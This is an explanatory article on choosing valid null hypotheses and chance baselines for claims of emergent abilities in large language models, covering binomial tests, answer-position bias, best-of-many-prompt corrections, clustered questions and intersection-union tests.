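# Choosing valid null baselines for claims about emergent abilities in AI

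## Emergence claims, null hypotheses and baselines

An emergence claim is a claim that an AI model has an ability that smaller or earlier models lacked. Some researchers also claim that the ability appeared suddenly or that nobody could have predicted it. Most emergence claims concern large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The evidence is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Because a score means little on its own, researchers compare it with a baseline, which may be the score from random guessing, an older model's score, or the score expected from a trend.

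The conclusions researchers can draw from the comparison depend on which baseline they choose and whether it amounts to a null hypothesis. A null hypothesis is the hypothesis that researchers try to reject with a test. It has to be exact enough to predict how often each possible score would occur if it were true. Rejecting it supports a competing hypothesis, called the alternative hypothesis.

### The 2022 definition and later uses

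The current usage of "emergent" goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), who call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By size they mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or the amount of computation used in training. They plotted scores against size and looked for a curve that stays near random up to some threshold and then rises well above random. On MMLU, a benchmark of questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The rise is starker in three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, according to figures cited by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) in *Large Language Models and Emergence*.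 A model that guesses gets a quarter of four-option questions right but almost no sums that it has to write out, so "near random" means a different score on each test.

Wei and colleagues also described techniques as emergent, using performance without the technique as the baseline instead of random guessing. A technique counts as emergent if it brings no improvement over that baseline until models are large enough. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, overtook ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters.

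The definition leaves open how small the "smaller models" have to be. A network with one or two parameters scores at random on everything, so almost any ability is emergent if the comparison model is small enough. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei grants this and credits the computational linguist Tal Linzen with suggesting that researchers name a threshold, though he doubts that many people are worried by the issue. Size is also an imperfect guide to ability. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 benchmarks, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance where the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 did not.

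Researchers have since used the word in several senses. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, found the 2022 definition to be the most common in the academic literature, and they note that it requires the larger models to beat random guessing. Other researchers call an ability emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. Krakauer and colleagues would restrict the term to cases where success at a task comes with a new and more compact representation inside the network, which no benchmark score can establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "emergent capabilities" for sudden jumps, including one in adding large numbers that followed a change of prompt. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares training steps of a single model and defines emergence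 as the earliest step where the model's most probable answer is correct. The researchers repeated each training run from ten random starting points, and at the smaller sizes only some runs acquired a simple repetition skill. One small model's failure at a task is therefore weak evidence about other models of that size.

The one-sentence definition of 2022 does not mention suddenness, although the flat-then-rising curve suggests it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly past a threshold, and notes that the suddenness is contested. Researchers still dispute how many of the jumps are artefacts of the scoring rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes the middle view that the choice of metric partly explains many of them and that some are real.

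### Four claims under one word

Suppose a new model gets 60 of 100 questions right on a reasoning test with four options per question. Its predecessors all got about 25. The developer announces that the model has an emergent ability to reason. The developer could be making any of four claims, each of which would be false under different conditions.

| The claim | What would be true if it were false |
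|---|---|
| The model scores above chance. | Its answers carry no information about the right answers, and it averages 25. |
| It does so by reasoning. | It reaches 60 some other way, such as memorised answers or a cue in the wording. |
| The ability came suddenly as models grew. | Scores rise gradually with size, and 60 lies on the gradual curve. |
| Progress between generations ran ahead of trend. | Earlier models' rate of progress predicts about 60 for the new model. |

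A null for any of these claims has to express the right-hand entry in numbers. That is easy for chance, but the other entries take more work, which differs by claim. A gradual curve requires scores from models of several sizes. A trend requires scores from a series of model generations and an estimate of how much they usually scatter around it. These two are easy to confuse because newer models are often larger, but a new generation typically also brings new data and training methods, so a jump between generations may have nothing to do with size.

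A baseline is even harder to set for the claim about reasoning. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of a capability relies on a theory of what it means to have that capability. In the running example, a developer with no theory of reasoning can't work out what a model would score without reasoning.

Attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language show what happens when researchers don't set a chance baseline. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes how trainers noted down the most impressive signs, such as the chimpanzee Washoe's "water bird" for a swan, without considering how often such a combination might occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs,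 and he suggested that apes might produce near-random strings of signs for things they like until the treat arrives. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues fault the earlier researchers for never stating a null hypothesis of this sort. Terrace's suggestion is a good rival explanation, but strictly it becomes a null only when someone calculates how often near-random signing would produce a string as apt as the ones on record.

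### Fisher's tea test

The standard example of a null that comes with numbers is a test of whether a lady can tell by taste if the milk or the tea went into a cup first. *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956; first published in 1935) describes the test. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four each way, and presents them in random order. The lady knows there are four of each kind and has to sort them into those two groups.

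Fisher's null is that the order of pouring has no influence on the lady's judgments. If that is true, choosing her four "milk first" cups is like drawing four cups from eight at random. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to pick four cups in order, and each set of four can be picked in 24 orders, so there are 70 distinct sets, of which only one is right. A lady with no ability would therefore sort the cups perfectly with probability 1/70, or about 1.4%. She would get three of the four right in 16 cases out of 70, two in 36, one in 16 and none in 1.

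The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a perfect sorting it is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. For three right it is 17 in 70, or about 24%, because the perfect sorting counts too. Researchers usually reject the null when the p-value is below 5%, so the lady has to be perfect. A p-value of 1.4% does not mean that there is a 1.4% chance she was guessing. That chance also depends on how believable her claim was beforehand. The p-value also does not measure how good her palate is.

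On the 100-question test, the same reasoning gives a p-value of less than one in a trillion for the new model's score of 60. This rules out pure guessing but doesn't establish which explanation should replace it.

A null hypothesis need not be that an ability is absent, although it often is. Fisher insisted that a null be exact, because otherwise it can't be used to calculate probabilities. In his example of a woman who claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first, the hypothesis that she can tell the difference is too vague, because it doesn't specify how often she would be right. The hypothesis that she is never wrong could serve as a null, and one mistake would refute it.

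The 1 in 70 also depends on how the experimenter prepares the cups. Fisher imagined someone adding sugar to all the milk-first cups and to none of the others. A lady who could taste the sugar but not the order of pouring might well group the sugared cups together. She would then only have to guess which group was which, so her chance of a perfect sorting would be 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 70. Fisher guarded against this by assigning the cups to the two treatments at random, so that other differences between cups could not line up systematically with the order of pouring.

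### Errors and power

A test like this can go wrong in two ways. A type I error is rejecting a true null, as when the lady is guessing and gets lucky. A type II error is retaining a false null, as when she can taste the difference but makes a mistake on one cup. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null when the null is false by a stated amount, and it equals one minus the type II error rate.

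The stated amount matters a great deal. In a variant that Fisher also considered, a coin toss decides the treatment of each of the eight cups. A guesser gets at least seven right 9 times in 256, or 3.5% of the time, so the lady may now make one mistake and still pass. If she judges each cup correctly four times in five, she will pass only about half the time. With 20 cups she would need 15 right, and with the same ability she would pass about 80% of the time. This is because the larger test has more power, or, as Fisher put it, is more sensitive.

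Low power weakens the evidence that smaller models lack an ability, which is half of an emergence claim. Fisher wrote that the null hypothesis is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved". A smaller model that gets 25 out of 100 has failed to show any ability, but it may still have some. It would need 33 right answers to beat chance at the 5% level, and a model whose true average is 30 would reach that only about three times in ten. Wei and colleagues found something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks, where small models that scored near random were still assigning steadily more probability to the correct answers.

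### One hypothesis or two

Fisher's test involves a single hypothesis, the null, which the experimenter either rejects or fails to reject. Fisher held that type II error has no meaning in such a test, because the test specifies only what to expect if the null is true.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson disagreed, remarking in 1928 that there would be no problem to solve if nobody were prepared to consider alternative hypotheses. The procedure they later developed, notably in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), tests a null against a stated alternative, so the experimenter can weigh one kind of error against the other. They compared this choice to a court's. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends on the consequences, and mathematics can only show how to control the two risks. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not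 Null Enough*, give the customary error rates as at most 5% for type I and usually 20% for type II, though sometimes as much as 40%. Present-day practice mixes the two schools, and Zhang (2020), in *The use and limitations of null-model-based hypothesis testing*, notes that the version now in general use has both a null and an alternative.

The choice between Fisher's scheme and Neyman and Pearson's matters considerably for emergence claims. Under Fisher's, a score of 60 counts only as evidence against guessing. Under Neyman and Pearson's, it also counts in favour of the researcher's alternative hypothesis. That alternative can safely be "the model does better than guessing", but not "the model reasons". A model can do better than guessing without reasoning, so guessing and reasoning don't cover every possibility.

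### Context and nulls

Many useful baselines put a score in context but are not nulls. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models now outscore PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. This comparison gives readers some sense of how high the models' scores are. But nobody expects a model with no grasp of science to score like a PhD-level expert, so the experts' score doesn't indicate what a model would score if it lacked the ability.

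The same number can be context for one claim and part of a null for another. If the claim is only that the new model is better than its predecessors, which scored 25, then "the new model is no better" is an adequate null, allowing for chance variation on a set of 100 questions. That score is not enough to test a claim that the ability came suddenly, because gradual progress would also have lifted the new model above its predecessors. The null for that claim has to specify by how much.

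Chance and the predecessors' score are separate baselines, although both are 25 in the running example. If the predecessors had scored 55, the new model's 60 would still beat chance by the same margin and with the same p-value, but its five-question lead over the older models could easily be luck.

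## When beating chance is a genuine test

Beating chance is a genuine test of one claim, that a model's answers carry some information about the correct answers. If the claim is false, the model would do just as well without reading the questions, and probability theory gives the probability of each possible score. The researcher must calculate the chance level for the specific test the model took. The textbook figure for four-option questions is 25%, but several common features of AI evaluations make it wrong.

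### The binomial test

Suppose a test has n questions and a guesser gets each one right with probability p, regardless of how it does on the others. The probability that it gets s or more right is

P(X ≥ s) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from s to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. This sum is the p-value of a score of s, and a researcher who rejects guessing when it falls below 5% is doing a binomial test. On 100 questions with four options each, p is 0.25. The sum comes to about 0.069 for 32 right answers and 0.045 for 33, which is where the pass mark of 33 in the first section comes from.

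A test of this length will usually fail to distinguish a model whose true accuracy is 30% from chance. It would need nearly 500 questions to do so four times in five.

Evaluators often replace the exact formula with the normal approximation (a bell curve), which is risky on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the approximation's 95% error bars contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the approximate error bar has zero width, even though uncertainty remains. A researcher testing whether a model beats guessing can avoid these problems by using the exact formula, which takes one line of code.

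The value of p depends on the test too. If the number of options varies from question to question, the chance level is the average of one divided by the number of options. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) calculates it this way. A test with 50 yes/no questions and 50 four-option questions therefore has a chance level of 37.5%. For more complicated scoring rules, it is often easiest to simulate a guesser. In one task from *CGBench* (2025), a benchmark on clinical genetics, models pick which codes for types of evidence apply to a case. The researchers found the chance level by drawing five codes at random, 100 times per case, and scoring each draw as a model's answer.

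### Skewed answers and skewed keys

Models often favour particular options, and answer keys often contain more of one letter than another. When both happen, a model can beat 25% without using the questions at all. Its expected score is the sum, over the options, of how often the model picks the option times how often the option is right. Suppose that A is the right answer to 40% of the questions and B, C and D to 20% each. A model that picks A 70% of the time and each other option 10% of the time should score

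0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.34.

On 100 such questions, this model would reach the supposed pass mark of 33 about two-thirds of the time. The table gives the expected score for other ways of answering the same test blind.

| Way of answering without reading the questions | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Each option equally often | 25% |
| Each option as often as it is right in the key | 28% |
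| A 70% of the time, the others 10% each | 34% |
| Always A | 40% |

Chance accuracy on a four-option test is 25% if either the guesses or the correct answers are spread evenly across the options. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, prove that a guesser who picks each of m options equally often scores 1/m on average, however uneven the key. Likewise, a model that guesses with a strong preference for one letter still averages 25% on a balanced key. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions, although the key was probably close to even. Its preference for D (or for the last option, since the two coincided) did not raise the chance level, and it seems to have lowered the system's score. When the researchers also showed it the options in other orders and took a vote, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

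Skewed model choices and skewed answer keys are both easy to find. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that on four-option questions OpenAI's and Meta's models of the time mostly favoured the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that most of the ten models it tested tended to put the right answer under A when they wrote multiple-choice maths questions. A benchmark written this way would inflate the score of any model that favours the first option.

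The skew can also differ between the models that an emergence claim compares. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of the small Qwen3-1.7B varied greatly with the position of the right answer. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt made almost all the models less sensitive to that position. So chance levels on the same test can differ between a small model and a large one, or between two prompts given to the same model.

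One remedy is to balance the answer key so that each position is correct equally often. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) ran each question four times, with the right answer in each position once. Some models avoided option D, but their average over the four runs was very close to their original score because the original key was already roughly balanced. Shuffling the options has a similar effect on the letters, but it doesn't balance the content of the answers. If "no" is the right answer to most questions, a model that always answers "no" will do well wherever the word appears in the list.

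This is why many researchers report a majority-class baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. No fixed set of preferences can average more than this, so a model that clearly beats it must be using information in the questions. The majority-class baseline can be much higher than chance. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images* (2026) tested a system that predicts people's answers on a five-point scale from pictures of where they eat. The system beat random guessing on all six questions but did worse than the majority-class baseline on two. On one of those two, it scored 30.0%, compared with 22.5% for random guessing and 39.3% for always giving the most common answer.

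A system that scores below the majority-class baseline may still have picked up some information. In the example above, a model with the 70/10/10/10 answer pattern that scored well over 34% would be doing better than that pattern explains, even if it stayed under 40%. For the claim that the answers carry any information at all, the right chance level is the agreement expected from the model's own answer frequencies. The majority-class baseline suits the stronger claim that the model is more useful than a constant answer.

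### The best of many prompts

A model's score can change a lot with the prompt, meaning the instructions and worked examples that come with each question. Researchers often try many prompts and report the best result, which gives a guesser many chances to be lucky. With ten independent prompts on the 100-question test, the probability that at least one reaches 33 is 1 − (1 − 0.045)^10, or about 37%. To bring the risk back under 5%, the researcher would have to require 38 right answers.

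Yauney and Mimno propose comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. Write F(k) for the probability that one guesser gets k or fewer questions right. All t guessers get k or fewer with probability F(k)^t, so the best of them gets exactly k with probability F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t. Averaging over all possible scores gives what they call the maximum random baseline:

(1/n) · Σ k · [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t], summed over k from 0 to n.

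For ten prompts on the 100-question test, this comes to nearly 32%. On 100 yes/no questions, it is 57.5%. With 1,000 yes/no questions, it would take more than 10,000 prompts to raise the baseline to 57.5%. With a single prompt, the formula gives the ordinary chance level.

Yauney and Mimno tried this on six language models of about 7 billion parameters, which they had compressed to make the setting harder. They used 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with one, two or four worked examples in the prompt, and tried up to 200 choices of examples each time. Of the 288 best scores, 255 beat ordinary chance, but only 199 beat the maximum random baseline. So 22% of the scores that beat chance were no higher than the average score of the best of an equal number of random guessers. These failures were concentrated in a few tasks, such as identifying languages and spotting formal fallacies.

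The problem was smaller in the re-analysed published work, where between 3% and 10% of above-chance results fell below the new baseline. The share was low mostly because the models in those studies were doing well anyway. I am more worried that people could seldom check this.

 

In a sample of 20 conference papers from 2023, three stated that they reported the best result from several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of times it had used the test questions, which is needed to compute the baseline.

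The maximum random baseline is an average, so a score can beat it without being statistically significant. A best-of-ten score of 33 is above the baseline of nearly 32, yet the best of ten random guessers would do at least as well 37% of the time. A significance test requires the tail probability, 1 − F(s − 1)^t, which Yauney and Mimno also provide. Their formulas treat the prompts as independent, but a model tends to give similar answers under different prompts. Ten prompts that all produced the same answers would amount to one attempt. The correction is therefore likely to be too strict, which is the safer error for an emergence claim.

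They also found that the best prompt from a search was more likely to beat chance on questions held back from that search if it had beaten the maximum random baseline than if it had beaten only ordinary chance. However, the stricter rule rejected some prompts that did work, and it was slightly less accurate overall at predicting performance on those questions (79% against 82%).

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies the same logic in a different setting. It compares targeted changes to a model's internal features with random changes, picking the best of several in both cases. The targeted changes still clearly outperformed the random ones on questions about books, but barely did on questions about paintings.

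Searching over tasks creates the same risk as searching over prompts. A guesser that sat 200 tests of 100 four-option questions would pass about nine of them. A researcher who searched a large collection such as BIG-Bench and reported only the tasks where a model beat chance would probably include some such chance passes. The software library *evalci* (2026) deals with a related problem in comparisons between models by adjusting the p-values for every comparison made, not only those the user might want to report.

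### Questions that come in groups

The binomial formula assumes that guesses on different questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. For example, a 100-question test might consist of 20 questions, each asked in five languages. A model that doesn't know the answers but makes the same guess in every language would get all five versions of a question right or all five wrong, so the test effectively has only 20 questions. The model would score 33 or more about 21% of the time, and the pass mark at the 5% level would be 45.

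In most groups of questions, scores are only partly correlated. To account for this, *GYROval* (2026) applies a formula from survey research to language models. If groups contain m questions on average and scores within a group have correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + ρ(m − 1). Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With five questions per group and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 100 questions give about as much information as 33 independent ones.

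Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of this grouping using Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) was three times as large once he allowed for questions sharing a passage, so DROP is only as precise as a test with roughly 1,000 independent questions. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 700 independent ones. The effect is much smaller for RACE-H, another reading test, whose 3,498 questions are equivalent to about 2,900.

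These figures come from models that understood much of what they read, and some passages are easier than others. If a model guesses independently on every question, the grouping has no effect, and the plain binomial test is correct for that null. The adjustment matters when uninformed guesses could be correlated, as in the example with languages, or when researchers want to generalise to new passages. Miller gives the same warning about asking a model each question several times, since ten answers to each of 100 questions are not 1,000 independent answers.

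### Open-ended answers

Guessing rarely works when a model has to write its own answer. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that picked numbers at random would get at least one problem right only 1.5% of the time. A single right answer is therefore enough to reject guessing at the 5% level, even if the model had memorised it, but solving one problem in 15 doesn't show that a model is good at competition maths.

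The same goes for the three-digit sums in the first section, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right. The most common sum of two three-digit numbers is 1,099, and someone who always gave that answer would be right once in 900 tries. On a test of 1,000 sums, ten right answers would be far more than that strategy could get by luck. If beating chance were enough to show an ability, the small model would already have counted as able to add three-digit numbers.

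The chance level for a free-form number depends on which answers the guesser considers. *What Does a Harness Repair?* treats such answers as having no chance level and uses the most common right answer as the baseline instead. Chance also stops being negligible when a model gets many attempts. With 1,000 attempts per problem, a program could solve every AIME problem by counting from 0 to 999. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this in real models. Some models solved about as many problems when they combined ten genuine attempts with a list of guesses made without looking at the question as they did when every attempt was genuine.

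### A test against chance in practice

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses chance as an explicit null in testing how many steps ahead a language model can plan without writing anything down. Each puzzle is a star-shaped network of numbered points, with several branches of equal length running out from a centre. The model sees a shuffled list of the links and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first point on the path from the centre to that end point. The number of points on each branch sets the depth of planning.

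Under the null, the model picks one of the centre's k neighbours at random and is right with probability 1/k. The researchers numbered the points at random and chose the target branch at random, so every neighbour was equally likely to be right. A model with skewed answers, such as one that always picks the first neighbour in the list, would therefore do no better than chance. They also left out branches with only two points, because a model can solve those by naming the point next to the target.

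They rejected guessing as an explanation only when the binomial p-value was at most 1 in 100,000. With ten branches and 100 puzzles, a guesser averages 10 right answers. A model needed 26 to pass, whereas 16 would have been enough at the 5% level. They tried networks with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and credited a model with planning at a given depth if it passed on any one of them. A guesser therefore had five chances at each depth, but the strict threshold kept its overall probability of passing to at most 1 in 20,000.

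| Model | Greatest depth at which it beat chance |
|---|---|
| Small network trained only on the puzzles (1.6 million parameters) | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, with extra training on the puzzles | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B, with extra training | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o, with extra training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with three worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

To compare networks with different numbers of branches (k), Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score, (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. GPT-4o's skill was nearly perfect on most networks at depth five but close to zero at depth six. After training on five-step puzzles, however, models could solve some puzzles of up to eight steps, which they never learned to do when trained directly on those longer puzzles.

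The researchers argue that any score above chance on these puzzles must reflect planning over several steps. The binomial test rules out only guessing, so the case for planning depends on how carefully they designed the puzzles to block other routes to the answer.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

Without worked examples, GPT-5.4 missed the threshold for beating chance at depth six. On the networks with ten branches, it got 25 of 100 puzzles right, one short of the threshold. A guesser would do that well about once in 76,000 attempts. The model failed only because the researchers set such a strict threshold and limited its test to 100 puzzles to save money. The Qwen models were tested on 2,048 puzzles, so an accuracy of about 13% would have been enough. With three worked examples, GPT-5.4's average skill at depth six rose from 0.19 to 0.63. The first result therefore didn't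 show that the model couldn't plan six steps ahead.

A score at the chance level does not rule out some ability, as with the smaller model in the first section. A model that gets 25 of 100 four-option questions right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 18% to 34%, according to the Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests. To show that a model lacks an ability, researchers have to say how large an effect would count as having it and use enough questions to detect an effect of that size.

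A score below chance can also hide an ability. On puzzles deeper than those they had trained on, several of Xu and colleagues' models did worse than guessing. Many of their wrong answers were points further along the correct branch, and for Qwen 2.5-7B these made up 95% of the errors. The models had found the right branch but stopped tracing it back before they reached the centre. A test that requires scores above chance counts this as failure.

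To support an emergence claim, the researcher has to test the difference between the larger and smaller models' scores. It isn't enough that the larger model beats chance and the smaller one doesn't. If the larger model gets 33 questions right and the smaller one 32, only the larger beats chance at the 5% level, but they are one question apart. Testing the difference usually takes more questions than people expect. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, checked how often small subsets of a benchmark rank two models in the same order as the full benchmark does. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, they could not reliably rank 51% of the pairs of 8-billion-parameter models they compared. Separating models with similar scores often took as many as 250 questions.

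## Why the null and the alternative must cover every possibility

Suppose nothing is wrong with the test on which the new model scored 60. The answer key is balanced, the developer used a single prompt, and a guesser would do this well less than once in a trillion attempts. The developer concludes that the model can reason. There is a short argument against drawing that conclusion:

1. Rejecting a null hypothesis establishes an alternative only if the two together cover every admissible answer to the question, so that one of them must be true.
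2. "The model guessed" and "the model reasoned" do not cover every answer to the question of how it scored 60. It could have memorised the answers or picked up a cue in the wording.
3. So rejecting "the model guessed" does not establish "the model reasoned".

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses exhaustive if it covers every admissible possibility. Hardly anyone would deny that a model can memorise answers, so the disputed question is whether the hypotheses have to be exhaustive. Ruling out guessing usually provides some evidence for the claimed ability, but often less than a reader might infer from the tiny p-value.

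### Relationships and explanations

Zhang takes the requirement from Sloep (1986), in *Null Hypotheses in Ecology*. The null and the alternative must be mutually exclusive, meaning that they can't both be true, and they must be exhaustive given the question of interest. Zhang applies this to a dispute over whether competition between bird species explains which islands they live on, but his three hypotheses carry over easily to the running example:

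- H0: the score is the result of guessing.
- H1: the score is the result of reasoning.
- H1*: the score is not the result of guessing.

H0 and H1* cover every possibility because H1* is the denial of H0. H1 is only one of the many ways H1* could be true, so H0 and H1 could both be false. A test that rejects H0 therefore supports H1*, and the developer needs further evidence to conclude H1.

According to Zhang, Sloep objected to the ecologists' pair of hypotheses because competition does not logically exclude random colonisation. Zhang replies that the two can't both be true, and that the real problem is that they leave out other explanations, such as differences in how far species can fly. He is right if each hypothesis is meant as the whole explanation, but then the pair also leaves out mixtures of the two. Similarly, a model that reasons through some questions, remembers the answers to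 others and guesses the rest fits neither H0 nor H1.

A drug trial avoids this problem. The null is that the drug doesn't lower blood pressure, and the alternative is that it does. (Zhang's text swaps the two labels.) Diet and exercise can lower blood pressure too, but the two hypotheses still cover every possibility because they are only about the drug's effect. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo to keep diet and exercise from distorting the result.

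Zhang uses cases like these to distinguish hypotheses about whether a relationship holds from hypotheses that explain a phenomenon. Controlled experiments usually test the first kind, and the relationship either holds or doesn't. The ecologists' hypotheses were of the second kind, and a phenomenon usually has several possible explanations.

Fisher's tea experiment tests whether the pouring order influences the lady's judgments. A perfect sorting is good evidence of some influence, but weaker evidence that she can taste the difference. Perhaps tea poured onto milk looks slightly paler and she is going by the colour. The experimenter would have to blindfold her to rule this out. Assigning the cups at random would not be enough, because the pouring order would itself cause the difference in colour.

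An experiment can give a yes-or-no answer to a question about a relationship, such as "Does the score fall when someone rewords the test questions?" Researchers usually have to work through several such questions to support an explanation of how a model got a score of 60.

### A calculation with three hypotheses

Suppose that, before a test, an observer considers only three ways a model might produce its answers. The observer gives guessing a probability of 0.5, a shortcut such as memorised answers 0.3, and the ability to reason 0.2. Suppose also that a model with either the shortcut or the ability would average 60 on this test.

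Bayes' rule gives the probabilities after the test. The observer multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. A model that averages 60 gets exactly 60 about 8% of the time, and a guesser does so about once in 10 trillion attempts. The guessing term is therefore practically zero, and the probability of the ability becomes

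(0.2 × 0.08) / (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.08) = 0.4.

Ruling out guessing doubled the probability of the ability, from 0.2 to 0.4, so the developer was right that it is some evidence for the ability. But it also doubled the probability of the shortcut, from 0.3 to 0.6, so the shortcut is still more probable. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about this test, so no score, even on a longer test of the same kind, could change the three-to-two ratio between them.

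A test on which the two hypotheses predict different scores would help. Suppose the developer rewords the 100 questions so that the shortcut no longer works. A model that relied on it now has to guess and should average 25, while a model that can reason should still average 60. The new model scores 55. That score is about 420 million times more probable if the model can reason than if it relied on the shortcut.

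| Hypothesis | Before testing | After 60 on the original questions | After 55 on the reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.5 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Shortcut | 0.3 | 0.6 | almost 0 |
| Ability | 0.2 | 0.4 | almost 1 |

The starting probabilities have little effect on the final column. An observer who began by thinking the shortcut a thousand times more probable than the ability would still end up almost certain of the ability. The middle column depends heavily on the starting probabilities, because the first test did not change the relative odds of the shortcut and the ability.

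A result that rules out guessing can even be evidence against the ability. Suppose the developer's theory of reasoning predicts 90 right answers instead of 60. A score of 60 is then about 40 times less probable if the model has the ability than if it is guessing. The binomial test still rejects guessing with the same tiny p-value, but the shortcut now has nearly all the probability. A researcher who tests only the null, without working out what the alternative predicts, would miss this.

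The calculation also depends on the list of explanations being complete. Suppose the new model had scored 40 on the reworded questions. Bayes' rule would give the shortcut a probability of about 96%, but only because the ability fits even worse. A model relying on the shortcut would get 40 or more about once in 1,500 attempts, and a model with the ability would get 40 or fewer about once in 24,000. It would be sensible to conclude that the list is missing an explanation, possibly a mixture of the two. A model that could reason through 20 of the questions, had memorised the answers to about 27 others and guessed the rest would average 60 on the original test and 40 on the reworded one.

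### Weakening the claim

The easiest repair is for the developer to claim only H1*, that the model did something other than guess. The binomial test supports this claim directly, but it is no longer the claim that made the result interesting. As Zhang points out, replacing H1 with H1* changes the question from how a pattern came about to whether it came about at random.

Zhang also argues that even with the weaker claim, researchers can't conclude that the null is true when the data match it, because two influences may have cancelled out. He gives the example of a badly designed trial in which one group takes a blood-pressure drug and a second drug, while the other group takes a placebo. If both groups end up with the same blood pressure, the first drug may have lowered it and the second raised it again.

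The same thing can happen to a smaller model that scores 25. Suppose it can solve 20 of the questions, but on the other 80 a tempting wrong option misleads it so often that it gets only five right. Its total is what a guesser would average. More questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the ability, because the model's true accuracy is 25%. Unlike low power, this problem has to be addressed by looking at which questions the model gets right and which wrong answers it chooses.

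### Widening the null

The more ambitious fix is to keep the claim about reasoning and broaden the null. The null changes from "the model guessed" to "the model guessed, had memorised the answers, or used a cue in the wording". The researcher tests each explanation separately and rejects the combined null only after rejecting all of them.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) applies it to generic drugs. Most generics need evidence of practical equivalence to the brand-name version before regulators approve them. The drug's effect has to be both "not too low" and "not too high", as RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, puts it. The null is that the effect is either too low or too high, and the manufacturer has to reject both possibilities.

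The p-value for the combined null is the largest of the separate p-values. Suppose the developer also writes a version of the questions without the suspected cue. A model that depended on the cue would average 25 on this version.

| Rival explanation | Test | Score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Original questions | 60 | less than 1 in a trillion |
| Memorised answers | Reworded questions | 55 | about 1 in 6 billion |
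| Cue in the wording | Questions without the cue | 31 | 0.10 |

The combined p-value is 0.10, so the developer can't reject the null at the 5% level. The very strong results against guessing and memorisation don't offset the weak one. With 33 right answers in the last row, the combined p-value would have been 0.045.

Unlike a search over many prompts, this procedure needs no correction for the number of tests, because it rejects the combined null only if every test rejects its rival. If one of the rivals is true, its test will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time, so the combined null can't be wrongly rejected more often than that.

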